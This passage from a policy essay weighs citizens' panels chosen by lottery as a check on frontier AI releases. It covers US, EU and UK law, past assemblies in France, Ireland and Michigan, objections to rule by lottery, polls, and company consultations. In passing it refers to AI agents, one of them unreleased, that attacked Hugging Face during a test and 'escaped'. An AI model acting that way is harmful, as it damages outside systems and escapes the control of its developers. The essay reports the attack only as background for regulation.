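A panel of shareholders chosen by lottery would represent investors, and many of the people at risk are not investors. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so they would fill about 90 of 100 seats if each share had an equal chance. Giving each shareholder an equal chance would be fairer, but it would still exclude the around four in ten American households that own no shares, even through a retirement account. All the members would also have a financial stake in the company, whereas much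 of the case for a citizens' panel is that most of its members would have none.

A company can consult its shareholders whenever it likes, so the legal obstacles are small. Making the result binding would be as hard as for any other panel. Shareholder votes on how to run a company are mostly advisory, and founders who control a majority of votes could vote down whatever an assembly recommended.

### Conditions from an attorney general

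The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because it needed them not to object to its restructuring. The conditions they obtained include regular meetings with OpenAI's executives and directors, and 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. They can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine such a transaction. They could have asked for a citizens' panel in the same agreement. But no charity controls Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, so charity law would not give an attorney general the same leverage over them.

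Any kind of company can be sued. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply regardless of OpenAI's nonprofit origins. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

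A judge is unlikely to create a panel unasked, because a remedy has to fit the violation the state proves. A settlement could go further. For example, OpenAI might agree not to restart dangerous tests after an escape until it had met a panel's conditions. If a judge turned the settlement into a court order, OpenAI could be held in contempt for ignoring the panel and would need the judge's permission to end the arrangement. Without a court order, a later attorney general could stop enforcing the settlement.

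State officials also answer to their own voters. Brody (2004) warns in *Whose Public?* that states can be parochial in how they police charities. A California attorney general would have an obvious reason to draw the panel from Californians, even though the attack affected a company with users all over the world.

### Conditions on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy models that a panel has not approved. Frazier's proposed council would work this way through federal contracts, and OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. Because a company can always give up the sales, the condition is strongest where government is a large customer or where private buyers copy the government's standards.

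US courts also limit how far a president can use contracts to make policy. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order barring contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law. An order imposing a panel on AI suppliers would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if an act of Congress authorised it.

States also buy AI. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites a March order that told state agencies to protect civil rights and privacy when they buy it. Governor Gavin Newsom could make a panel's approval another condition of purchase, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, could remove that condition by signing a new order.

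### Who may hold public power

A legislature can give a panel power over an unwilling company by requiring a licence for each release or creating a power to stop one. In the United States, the Constitution restricts who may exercise such power for the federal government. People who hold continuing positions and exercise significant federal authority are "officers". The president must appoint them with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior officers. The Constitution does not provide for appointing officers by lottery.

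Trial jurors do not hold continuing positions, since they serve for only one case. A panel that Congress convened for a single model might be treated similarly, but a standing panel with 18-month terms would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Mascott (2018), in *Who Are "Officers of the United States"?*, argues that "officer" originally had a broader meaning than under the modern test and covered anyone with ongoing responsibility for a duty set by statute. On that reading, much of the panel's secretariat would also need a constitutional appointment.

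If the members were private citizens and not officers, the objection would instead be that Congress had given regulatory power to private people. In 1936 the Supreme Court relied on that objection to strike down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court later accepted arrangements in which private groups proposed rules and a government agency decided whether to adopt them.

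The safest federal design would therefore be level 2, in which the panel writes a decision and an official, such as the secretary of commerce, has a short fixed period to adopt it or reject it with reasons. Congress could make rejection politically awkward by requiring the official to explain it in public, but if Congress removed the power to reject, a developer would have a strong case for having the law struck down.

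These rules do not apply to a company that gives a panel power over itself by contract. The federal appointment rules also do not bind the states, so California could give a panel more power than Congress could, subject to the state's constitution. Britain's Parliament could give a panel binding power by an ordinary act. Courts in all these places would expect a public body to give a developer a fair hearing before stopping its product, or soon afterwards in an emergency.

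### Where a panel could fit into existing law

California already has much of the legal structure needed. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. A citizens' panel could not be one of the verification organisations, because the state will certify only bodies with enough technical expertise, but it could help decide what they test for.

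In November the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four experts, proposed going further. Its main recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. A citizens' panel could decide how much risk the standards allow, then use those findings to check whether the standards were working. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials might also assign evaluations to auditors, which would make the panel's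 evidence more independent because companies would no longer hire their own.

The proposals would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. A panel could not act that quickly, but it could review the official investigation that would follow each shutdown. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

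OpenAI groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as frameworks with shared core requirements. It wants a federal law to build on them and require companies to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks. If a company's framework named a panel, the auditor would have to check whether the company had obeyed the panel. The panel would still be the company's own creation, because this approach enforces companies' promises without dictating what they must promise.

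#### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Experts chosen by the Commission can alert it to dangers, and a separate forum lets industry, academics and civil society give their views. Neither the experts nor the forum's members are chosen by lottery. The Commission has convened citizens' panels on other subjects and could ask one how much risk from AI is acceptable. The EU's code of practice largely leaves developers to decide that. The Commission could take a panel's advice under its existing powers, but the EU would have to amend the Act to make the panel's decisions binding.

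The White House accord has even less force because it relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The board committees that are to review compliance could put their hardest questions to a panel and publish its answers, but a company could end that practice or leave the accord without penalty.

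#### The power to stop proposed in Britain

Britain has no law that lets anyone halt a frontier model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, counts this among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, along with the lack of a definition of acceptable risk. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it heard that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the regulator the committee wants, which could pause dangerous training and tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies'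 voluntary cooperation.

The committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. That rules out giving a panel the final say, but a panel could still advise ministers. Since ministers would have to write the missing definitions, they could ask a panel to draft them and then explain to Parliament any changes they made to the draft. The regulator would then enforce limits that members of the public had helped to set.

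### Proposals before the new US Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they would still need Republican votes to override a veto by President Trump.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes two bills that would let federal officials halt AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Those penalties could become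 a serious cost within weeks, unlike a $1 million fine.

The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model and were taking part in a test, so the bill would apparently not have covered the attack that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, which makes it a better template for a panel's remit.

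Two other proposals would act earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a safety agency. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies much like national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, in which Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, every company would need a new charter after ten years, and dangerous systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

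As these accounts describe them, none of the proposals gives a role to people chosen by lottery. Jayapal's proposal comes closest, because it would reserve a board seat for a public-interest advocate. A citizens' panel could choose that advocate, who would learn much about the company but whom the other directors could easily outvote. Under the FRONTIER Act, a panel could advise the commerce secretary in advance on which risks count as catastrophic, but the secretary would still decide whether to issue an emergency order.

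Congress could also prevent states from experimenting. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government power to block releases. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, now wants to preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. If the original version passed, California might be unable to make a panel part of its safety standards, even if its legislature voted for one.

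## Advice or binding decisions

Most citizens' assemblies can only advise. Some governments have promised to do more with the advice than they had to, and their record suggests how an AI company might treat a panel it was free to ignore. A few panels have had the power to make binding decisions, which raises the question of whether unelected people should have it.

### France: 149 proposals and a promise

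*Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens' Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022) describes climate assemblies as a possible answer to governments' failure to adopt ambitious policies. But a government that has avoided a problem for years may not like an assembly's solution any better than the ones it already knew.

In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised that its most fully developed proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulation, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). The convention's 150 members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 unfiltered, according to Natura Sciences, a French environmental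 news site.

Estimates of how many proposals France adopted from its climate convention vary widely. European Alternatives, a campaign group, counts 15 that had taken effect by mid-2021, or about a tenth. Antoine Vergne, an enthusiast for the convention, puts the share at a little over 60%. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), the most careful count, found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. Its publisher, a network that supports climate assemblies, had an interest in a high figure.

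Most of the disagreement is about the modified proposals. If we leave them out, the counts are about 10% in 2021 and 20% in 2025, and the four years between them could explain the difference. Whether to include them depends on how much a proposal can change and still be the same proposal:

- The convention wanted to make ecocide, or severe environmental destruction, a crime. The government created a lesser offence, and the members gave it 2.7 out of 10 for its response.
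- The convention wanted labels showing products' environmental impact. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) complained in its own comparison that the government's bill made the labels depend on an evaluation of trials, without specifying whether it meant the trials already under way.
- The convention wanted more compostable packaging. The government pointed to €80 million to help towns meet their duties on food and garden waste. Réseau Action Climat, a coalition of campaigners, lists this among 12 measures that the government considered at least partly done but had left out of the 2021 budget bill.

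A percentage also counts every proposal equally, however much each would cut emissions. European Alternatives adds that the members meant their proposals to work as a package, so a government that adopts most of them but leaves out the hardest could claim a high percentage and still miss the target.

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to more detailed recommendations. A developer would probably treat its advisory panel the same way, for example by accepting a request to publish more test results but declining one to postpone a launch. The panel could make acceptance more likely by writing rules that the company could adopt word for word. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention met, so the members did more than endorse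 existing government plans.

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it could not keep. Macron could send a bill to parliament, but he could not make parliament pass it unchanged. A referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers first had to agree on the wording and did not. These limits on Macron's power do not excuse the government for weakening proposals before parliament saw them. Giraudet (2022), who observed the convention with colleagues, calls for a stronger commitment structure to determine how an authority follows up on an assembly's proposals. An AI company's chief executive who made the same promise as Macron would have less excuse for breaking it, because chief executives usually control releases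 themselves.

Graham Smith, who co-wrote the 2025 count, thinks the members' sense of failure came partly from not knowing how slowly laws are made. In Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies are real utopias*, he points out that ambitious measures often take years. That is a fair defence of a climate policy, but if a panel recommends a safeguard for a new model and the company adopts it two years later, people will have used the model for two years without it.

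### Ireland: the voters decide

Ireland's assemblies are the usual example of success, and Landemore and colleagues credit them with leading to constitutional change on same-sex marriage and abortion. But the assemblies could not change the constitution themselves, because both houses of parliament must pass an amendment and voters must then approve it.

The convention that considered same-sex marriage had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members supported it, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair discussed abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all cases. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow it without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's recommendations that autumn. It backed repeal of the ban but rejected the recommendation to allow abortion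 for serious fetal abnormalities that were not fatal. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved repeal.

Politicians had several chances to stop these proposals, and they did stop others. For example, the government agreed to hold a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, as the convention had recommended, but later dropped the idea.

An assembly's recommendation also doesn't guarantee public support. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected amendments on the family and on care, by 68% and 74% respectively, after an assembly on gender equality had recommended changing those parts of the constitution. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on the state's duty to support carers, however, and voters might have accepted the original.

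Nobody could hold a referendum on every AI model, but voters could decide whether a panel should exist and what powers it should have. People outside the panel would then have a say in its authority, though not in its decisions.

### East Belgium and the European Union: a duty to reply

East Belgium's parliament may reject what its citizens' panels recommend, but it has to explain why. Panel members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister then reply to each one, and discuss the replies with the panel members at a second public meeting.

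The first panels dealt with nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing. Parliament has replied as the rules require and has acted on some of the recommendations. But there seems to be no independent count like the French one, and a parliament that reports on its own follow-up can describe an existing policy as a response. The duty to reply has at least made it difficult for politicians to ignore a report. Such a duty should also be easier to enforce against a company than a promise to "take account of" a panel's views, because anyone can see whether a reply has appeared.

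The European Commission has made a vaguer commitment. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and gave the Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. They discussed subjects including AI, social media and technological sovereignty. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work on democratic resilience, a promise it could keep even if it rejected all 23. It is too early to know how many it will adopt, and because the commitment is so vague, people will probably argue about the total, as they did in France.

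### Research on what assemblies change

One Project recommends *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, People Powered's January 2026 review of nearly 70 peer-reviewed studies. One Project also cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which taking part in deliberation increased people's political knowledge and improved their reasoning.

An assembly's effects on policy are much harder to measure than its effects on participants, because nobody knows what the government would have done without the assembly. Ireland might have legalised same-sex marriage anyway, perhaps a few years later.

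Effects on public trust are also hard to isolate. Rose favours panels that tell experts what the public values and leave the technical work to them. He cites Audrey Tang's finding that Taiwanese citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, while the government introduced digital consultation and other reforms. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, and either could account for much of the rise.

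### Gdańsk: a mayor's promise

After floods in July 2016, the Polish city of Gdańsk convened an assembly of about 60 residents, chosen by lottery, to consider how to prepare for heavy rain. The mayor, Paweł Adamowicz, promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of members supported, but kept his discretion over those with a smaller majority. The city later held assemblies on air pollution and civic participation under the same rule.

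Polish law did not require the mayor of Gdańsk to do any of this. The promise held because he had made it publicly and in clear terms, so any resident could see whether a recommendation had reached 80%. Most of the questions also concerned things the city already controlled, such as drainage and monitoring, so he rarely needed anyone else's consent. Macron's promise was weaker on both points because he had not defined "without filter" and needed parliament's approval to keep it. Flood prevention in Gdańsk was also an easier subject than climate policy in France, where many people did not want to pay more to drive or fly.

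A developer's chief executive could promise, as the mayor of Gdańsk did, to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of a citizens' panel supports, but that is a demanding threshold. If 75% of the public would support a safeguard after hearing the evidence, a panel of 100 people drawn purely at random would reach 80% only about 15% of the time. In Gdańsk, the elected mayor decided what to do with recommendations that fell short. At a frontier developer, that choice would fall to the people whose decision the panel was supposed to check, so a lower threshold would make more sense there. A later chief executive could also drop the promise, as a new mayor of Gdańsk could.

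### Michigan: final authority in the constitution

State legislators in the United States often draw the electoral districts they will run in. In November 2018, 61% of Michigan's voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that took this job from the legislature and gave it to a commission of 13 citizens. Four are Democrats, four are Republicans and five belong to neither party.

The commission's members have to apply, so it isn't a citizens' assembly. Recent politicians, party officials, lobbyists and their close relatives are ineligible. More than 9,000 people applied for the first commission. The secretary of state's office picked 200 of them by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the state's population. The leaders of the two parties in the legislature could then remove up to 20 names between them, and a final lottery in August 2020 picked the 13 members.

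The commission's maps become law without the approval of the legislature or the governor. To adopt a map, the commission needs a majority that includes at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two members who belong to neither party. If it cannot agree, the members rank one another's maps under a fixed procedure that always produces a result. A court can strike down a map, but only the commission can adopt a replacement. The constitution also guarantees its budget and lets it hire its own staff and lawyers, so legislators can't cut off its money when they dislike its work.

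Opponents sued in federal court to stop the commission before it had drawn any maps, and lost. It adopted its first maps in December 2021. Two years later, federal judges threw out 13 legislative districts in and around Detroit because the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing them. The members had followed their own experts' advice on complying with voting-rights law. The commission then redrew the districts. It kept its authority after a serious mistake because the constitution provided both a way to correct it and someone to do so. An AI panel would make mistakes too, and a developer should be able to challenge them in court without the court handing the decision back to the developer.

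Redistricting in Michigan is also the closest parallel to the conflict of interest at an AI company. Voters took map-drawing away from legislators, who stood to gain from it, and gave it to a citizens' commission. The task was narrow enough for the state constitution to rank the criteria. A panel ruling on AI releases would need similar criteria, such as the acceptable level of risk, and nobody has yet agreed on them. It would also have to rule far more often than the commission, which draws new maps once every ten years.

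### Should people chosen by lottery hold power?

#### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels binding power in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a democracy, people should be able to see the laws they obey as their own, or at least to contest them and get reasons they could accept.
2. Deliberation changes the minds of a panel's members, so their conclusions may differ from what everyone else thinks.
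3. People outside the panel haven't heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion. If its decision binds them, they have to obey conclusions that nobody has persuaded them to share.
4. They did not choose the members and cannot remove them, so they are deferring blindly.

Lafont argues that a citizen cannot assume she would have reached an assembly's conclusions just because its members resemble the public, since the members usually disagree with one another. A South Korean who opposed the two nuclear reactors could learn that most of the panel wanted to finish them, but not whether she would have ended up in that majority. She would learn only what people like her think on average, which is a reason to reconsider her view but not to give it up.

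Lafont would keep panels but use them to start public debate rather than end it, for instance by showing that people turn against a policy once they study it. On this view, an AI panel should publish its findings and leave the public to put pressure on the company and the legislature.

The best reply to Lafont is that people already obey many officials they neither chose nor can dismiss, including judges and central bankers. Such deference isn't blind if the officials have a limited job, give reasons and are bound by a law that voters can change. Michigan's voters created their redistricting commission by constitutional amendment in 2018, and they could abolish it the same way. Lafont can fairly answer that this one vote gave people little control over a map drawn in 2021. But voters also have little control over any one of the hundreds of votes a legislator casts once elected. Her objection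 seems strongest against a panel with a broad remit that nobody outside it can revoke.

#### The defence of rule by lottery

Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections are only one way to choose representatives, and not an especially equal one, because voters tend to pick people who are richer, better educated and more self-assured than they are. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power and produces a more varied group, which she expects to make better decisions because its members approach a problem in different ways. She thinks members should be accountable through published reasons, frequent rotation, and the right of other citizens to force a referendum.

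Her claim about better decisions is partly a prediction, and it depends on the members getting good information. Variety does not help much if everyone has read the same misleading briefing. Her answer to Lafont also depends heavily on her safeguards. Without the right to a referendum, people outside the assembly could read its reasons but have no way to overturn its decisions.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *Against Elections* (2014) and *Lottocracy* (2024) that elections don't keep politicians responsive to voters on complicated subjects. Voters can punish politicians only if they know what the politicians are doing and whether it is any good, and on these subjects most don't. Companies with a lot of money at stake do know, and they can help fund campaigns and reward politicians who cooperate, so politicians end up answering to them. Guerrero would replace the general legislature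 with separate bodies for single subjects such as farming or health. Each would have about 300 members, chosen by lottery for three-year terms, who would learn from experts before making laws.

Assembly members have no campaigns to fund, so they are harder to influence with money for campaigns, but a company could still offer them jobs afterwards. An elected politician who took such an offer would at least risk losing votes. The failure of elections also doesn't prove that lotteries would do better, and no modern country has tried governing itself by lottery. Guerrero's criticism of elections is more convincing than his case for lotteries. The criticism does fit AI well, since few voters could explain what a capability threshold is, and the developers wrote the existing ones.

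#### When the alternative is a company

Lafont compares a panel with an elected parliament. If we compare it with a frontier developer's executives instead, most of her argument counts against the executives. The public did not choose them and cannot remove them, and they don't resemble the public and gain from a launch. A nurse whose hospital an AI agent might attack defers more blindly to OpenAI's chief executive than she would to 100 people chosen by lottery who had to publish their reasons.

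An executive could reply that deciding when to sell his company's product is an ordinary freedom and doesn't amount to governing anyone, whereas a panel that forbids the sale is using force and needs democratic permission. This is a good reply for a new chatbot voice, which people can ignore if they dislike it, but a poor one for a model that can break into a hospital's network, because the hospital can't opt out.

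The reply does show that it matters who sets up the panel. If a legislature creates it by statute, elected representatives have given it permission to use force and can take that permission back. A panel created by a company has only the company's consent. That consent allows the panel to restrict the company, but it gives people outside the company no reason to accept a risk the panel has approved.

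From Lafont's point of view, approvals are therefore more troubling than refusals. If a panel wrongly refuses a release, people lose benefits for a while, which could be serious if the model would have sped up medical research. But approving a release exposes everyone else to a danger that 100 strangers found acceptable, and the company can cite the approval whenever something goes wrong. Regulators should still be able to intervene after a panel approves a release, and injured people should still be able to sue.

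A legislature could also regulate releases itself or through a new agency, so the company is not the only alternative to a panel. If a panel made the problem look solved and discouraged the legislature from acting, the public might have less control than before.

A panel that binds a company is easier to justify than one that binds a parliament. The panel could hold back a model for a fixed period, and the legislature could overrule it by a public vote. Voters could then remove the people with the final say, which answers most of Lafont's objection. The legislature would be slow, but it would have to act only when it disagreed with the panel.

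### What the polls show

The most favourable poll result for citizen panels on AI is also the hardest to check. One Project cites 66% support for panels "helping set AI rules" from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, but gives no date, sample size or question wording. It also reports that 79% worry the government has no plan for job losses caused by AI. That figure appears in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which gives the full question and a sample of 6,594 people surveyed on 11 March 2026, but includes no question about citizen panels.

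The 66% must therefore come from another survey, and the question's original wording does not seem to be public. That survey may be older, because One Project says support holds among Trump, Biden and swing voters, while the March document compares Trump, Harris and swing voters. Until Blue Rose or One Project publishes the question, the figure is weak evidence even for an advisory panel, because "helping" could mean anything from answering a questionnaire to voting on a release.

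The wording matters because some of Blue Rose's other questions push people towards an answer. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, criticizes one that asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if it limited tech companies' profits, and giving tech companies incentives to innovate, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. 58% chose the workers and 20% the companies. ITIF also notes that Blue Rose's document ends by measuring which messages win support for Democrats. ITIF does not discuss the question about panels, so these criticisms don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to want to see its exact wording.

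Other polls find support for a public role but not much enthusiasm. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a national survey from spring 2026 in which Americans preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Among principles for a good future with AI, 43% rated community input "very important", against 90% for child safety. In the same survey, 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% trusted tech companies and 37% trusted elected officials. Fathom campaigns for independent experts to verify AI systems, so the high trust in experts suits its case, but it has found the same ranking in three surveys. If people trust tech companies more than politicians, a panel may gain little public support from a legislature's backing, even though its legal authority depends on one.

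Pollsters have mostly not offered citizens' panels as an option. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership or no oversight. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers take as a sign that many people have not made up their minds. Some of them might have chosen a citizens' panel if it had been listed. US voters were similarly divided in a Fox News poll, with 28% wanting the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

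In Britain, a report publicised by the University of Edinburgh calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The proposal is consistent with a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, in which 60% of adults did not feel they had meaningful input into the government's decisions about AI. But people who want more input may not want an assembly's decisions to be binding. A pollster could test this by asking people whether a randomly chosen panel should be able to delay a model that its developer wants to release, and whether they would accept the panel's decision if they disagreed with it.

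## Keeping the panel independent of the company

AI companies have run public consultations since 2022. None of the eight in the table dealt with a release, and a company had at least some control over the question in all of them. Meta lists the five that it ran or joined, and Landemore gives the size of the largest.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Who chose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
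| Meta, 2022 | 257 people in five countries | Climate misinformation | Meta |
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Meta |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | How AI models should behave | The teams, within OpenAI's limits |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model | Anthropic and a nonprofit partner |
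| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for chatbots | Meta |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should treat users | Meta |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers a model should give | OpenAI |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents | Six companies, with Stanford |

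### What the companies did with the answers

Most of Meta's forums follow a method from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, study briefing materials, talk online in groups of eight to ten, question experts and answer the survey again. In the 2023 forum, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, according to Social Media Today. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* adds that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them.

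Meta says the forums "inform" its products and policies. The one change it names is mute assist, a speech-detection tool for people who build virtual worlds, which followed the forum on bullying. Meta also says it picks topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Under that rule, a forum could discuss what safeguards chatbots need in general, but not whether Meta should release its next model.

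In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to set rules for AI. Teams could take a question from OpenAI's list, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, or write their own. But OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) limited the grants to how models behave, because the company could then compare a model that followed the public's rules with one that didn't. The same announcement said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the grants did not cover those decisions.

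OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the funded teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. OpenAI then set up a staff team to build public input into its models.

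In 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, and explained their rankings. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political, sexual and graphic content, and over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

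OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially the platform-level rules that users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, had a more direct effect on a model. The company merged duplicates among the principles that participants proposed, reworded some and trained an experimental model on the result. Landemore reports that in some areas the outputs were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later used one clause in a released model, but did not ask the public to help write its January 2026 constitution. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer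 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to get from it. The users did not discuss anything with each other, and people who don't use Claude were not included.

The industry-wide forum of November 2025 involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the topics as questions the industry was already considering. Participants liked the idea of AI agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones, though they were more open to these if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but doesn't name anything the company will change because of them.

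Only a little of this work has continued in 2026. The organisers plan a second industry-wide forum this year with more companies, again on AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in ways to collect public feedback. Neither the plan for the forum nor OpenAI's statement mentions releases.

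### The charge that participation is publicity

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned applicants about "participation washing", which means consulting people to look democratic without giving them any influence. Critics could fairly point to how companies have presented their own results. Meta highlighted the finding that most participants thought well of AI. OpenAI said at the top of its 2025 report that people "largely agree" with its Model Spec, although the company had chosen the prompts, written the possible answers and supplied the model that measured the agreement.

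Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, said of company consultations while at Meta that "the commitment is very real", in an interview with Democracy Technologies. But in June 2026, after he had left, he wrote that many early efforts to consult the public on AI had seemed "nice to have" and were easy to keep apart from core governance. He did not single out Meta, and he still supports public consultation by companies.

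Some evidence also favors the companies. Stanford publishes full reports on Meta's forums, such as *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), so Meta can't hide a result it dislikes. OpenAI released its data and listed the weaknesses of its method, including that the heavy use of automation might not offer enough legitimacy. A company can also learn something useful from the public without sharing any power. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums on AI at level 1 of their scale, where a process only informs the company. Running a level 1 process is honest as long as the company doesn't describe it as something more.

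We can check whether a company has ever accepted a recommendation that took much money or time to carry out, even though we can't tell what motivates it. Mute assist and some wording changes in the Model Spec probably took little of either, and none of the companies' accounts describes a recommendation that took a lot. A release panel would soon provide a better test, because any delay to a release would cost the company money.

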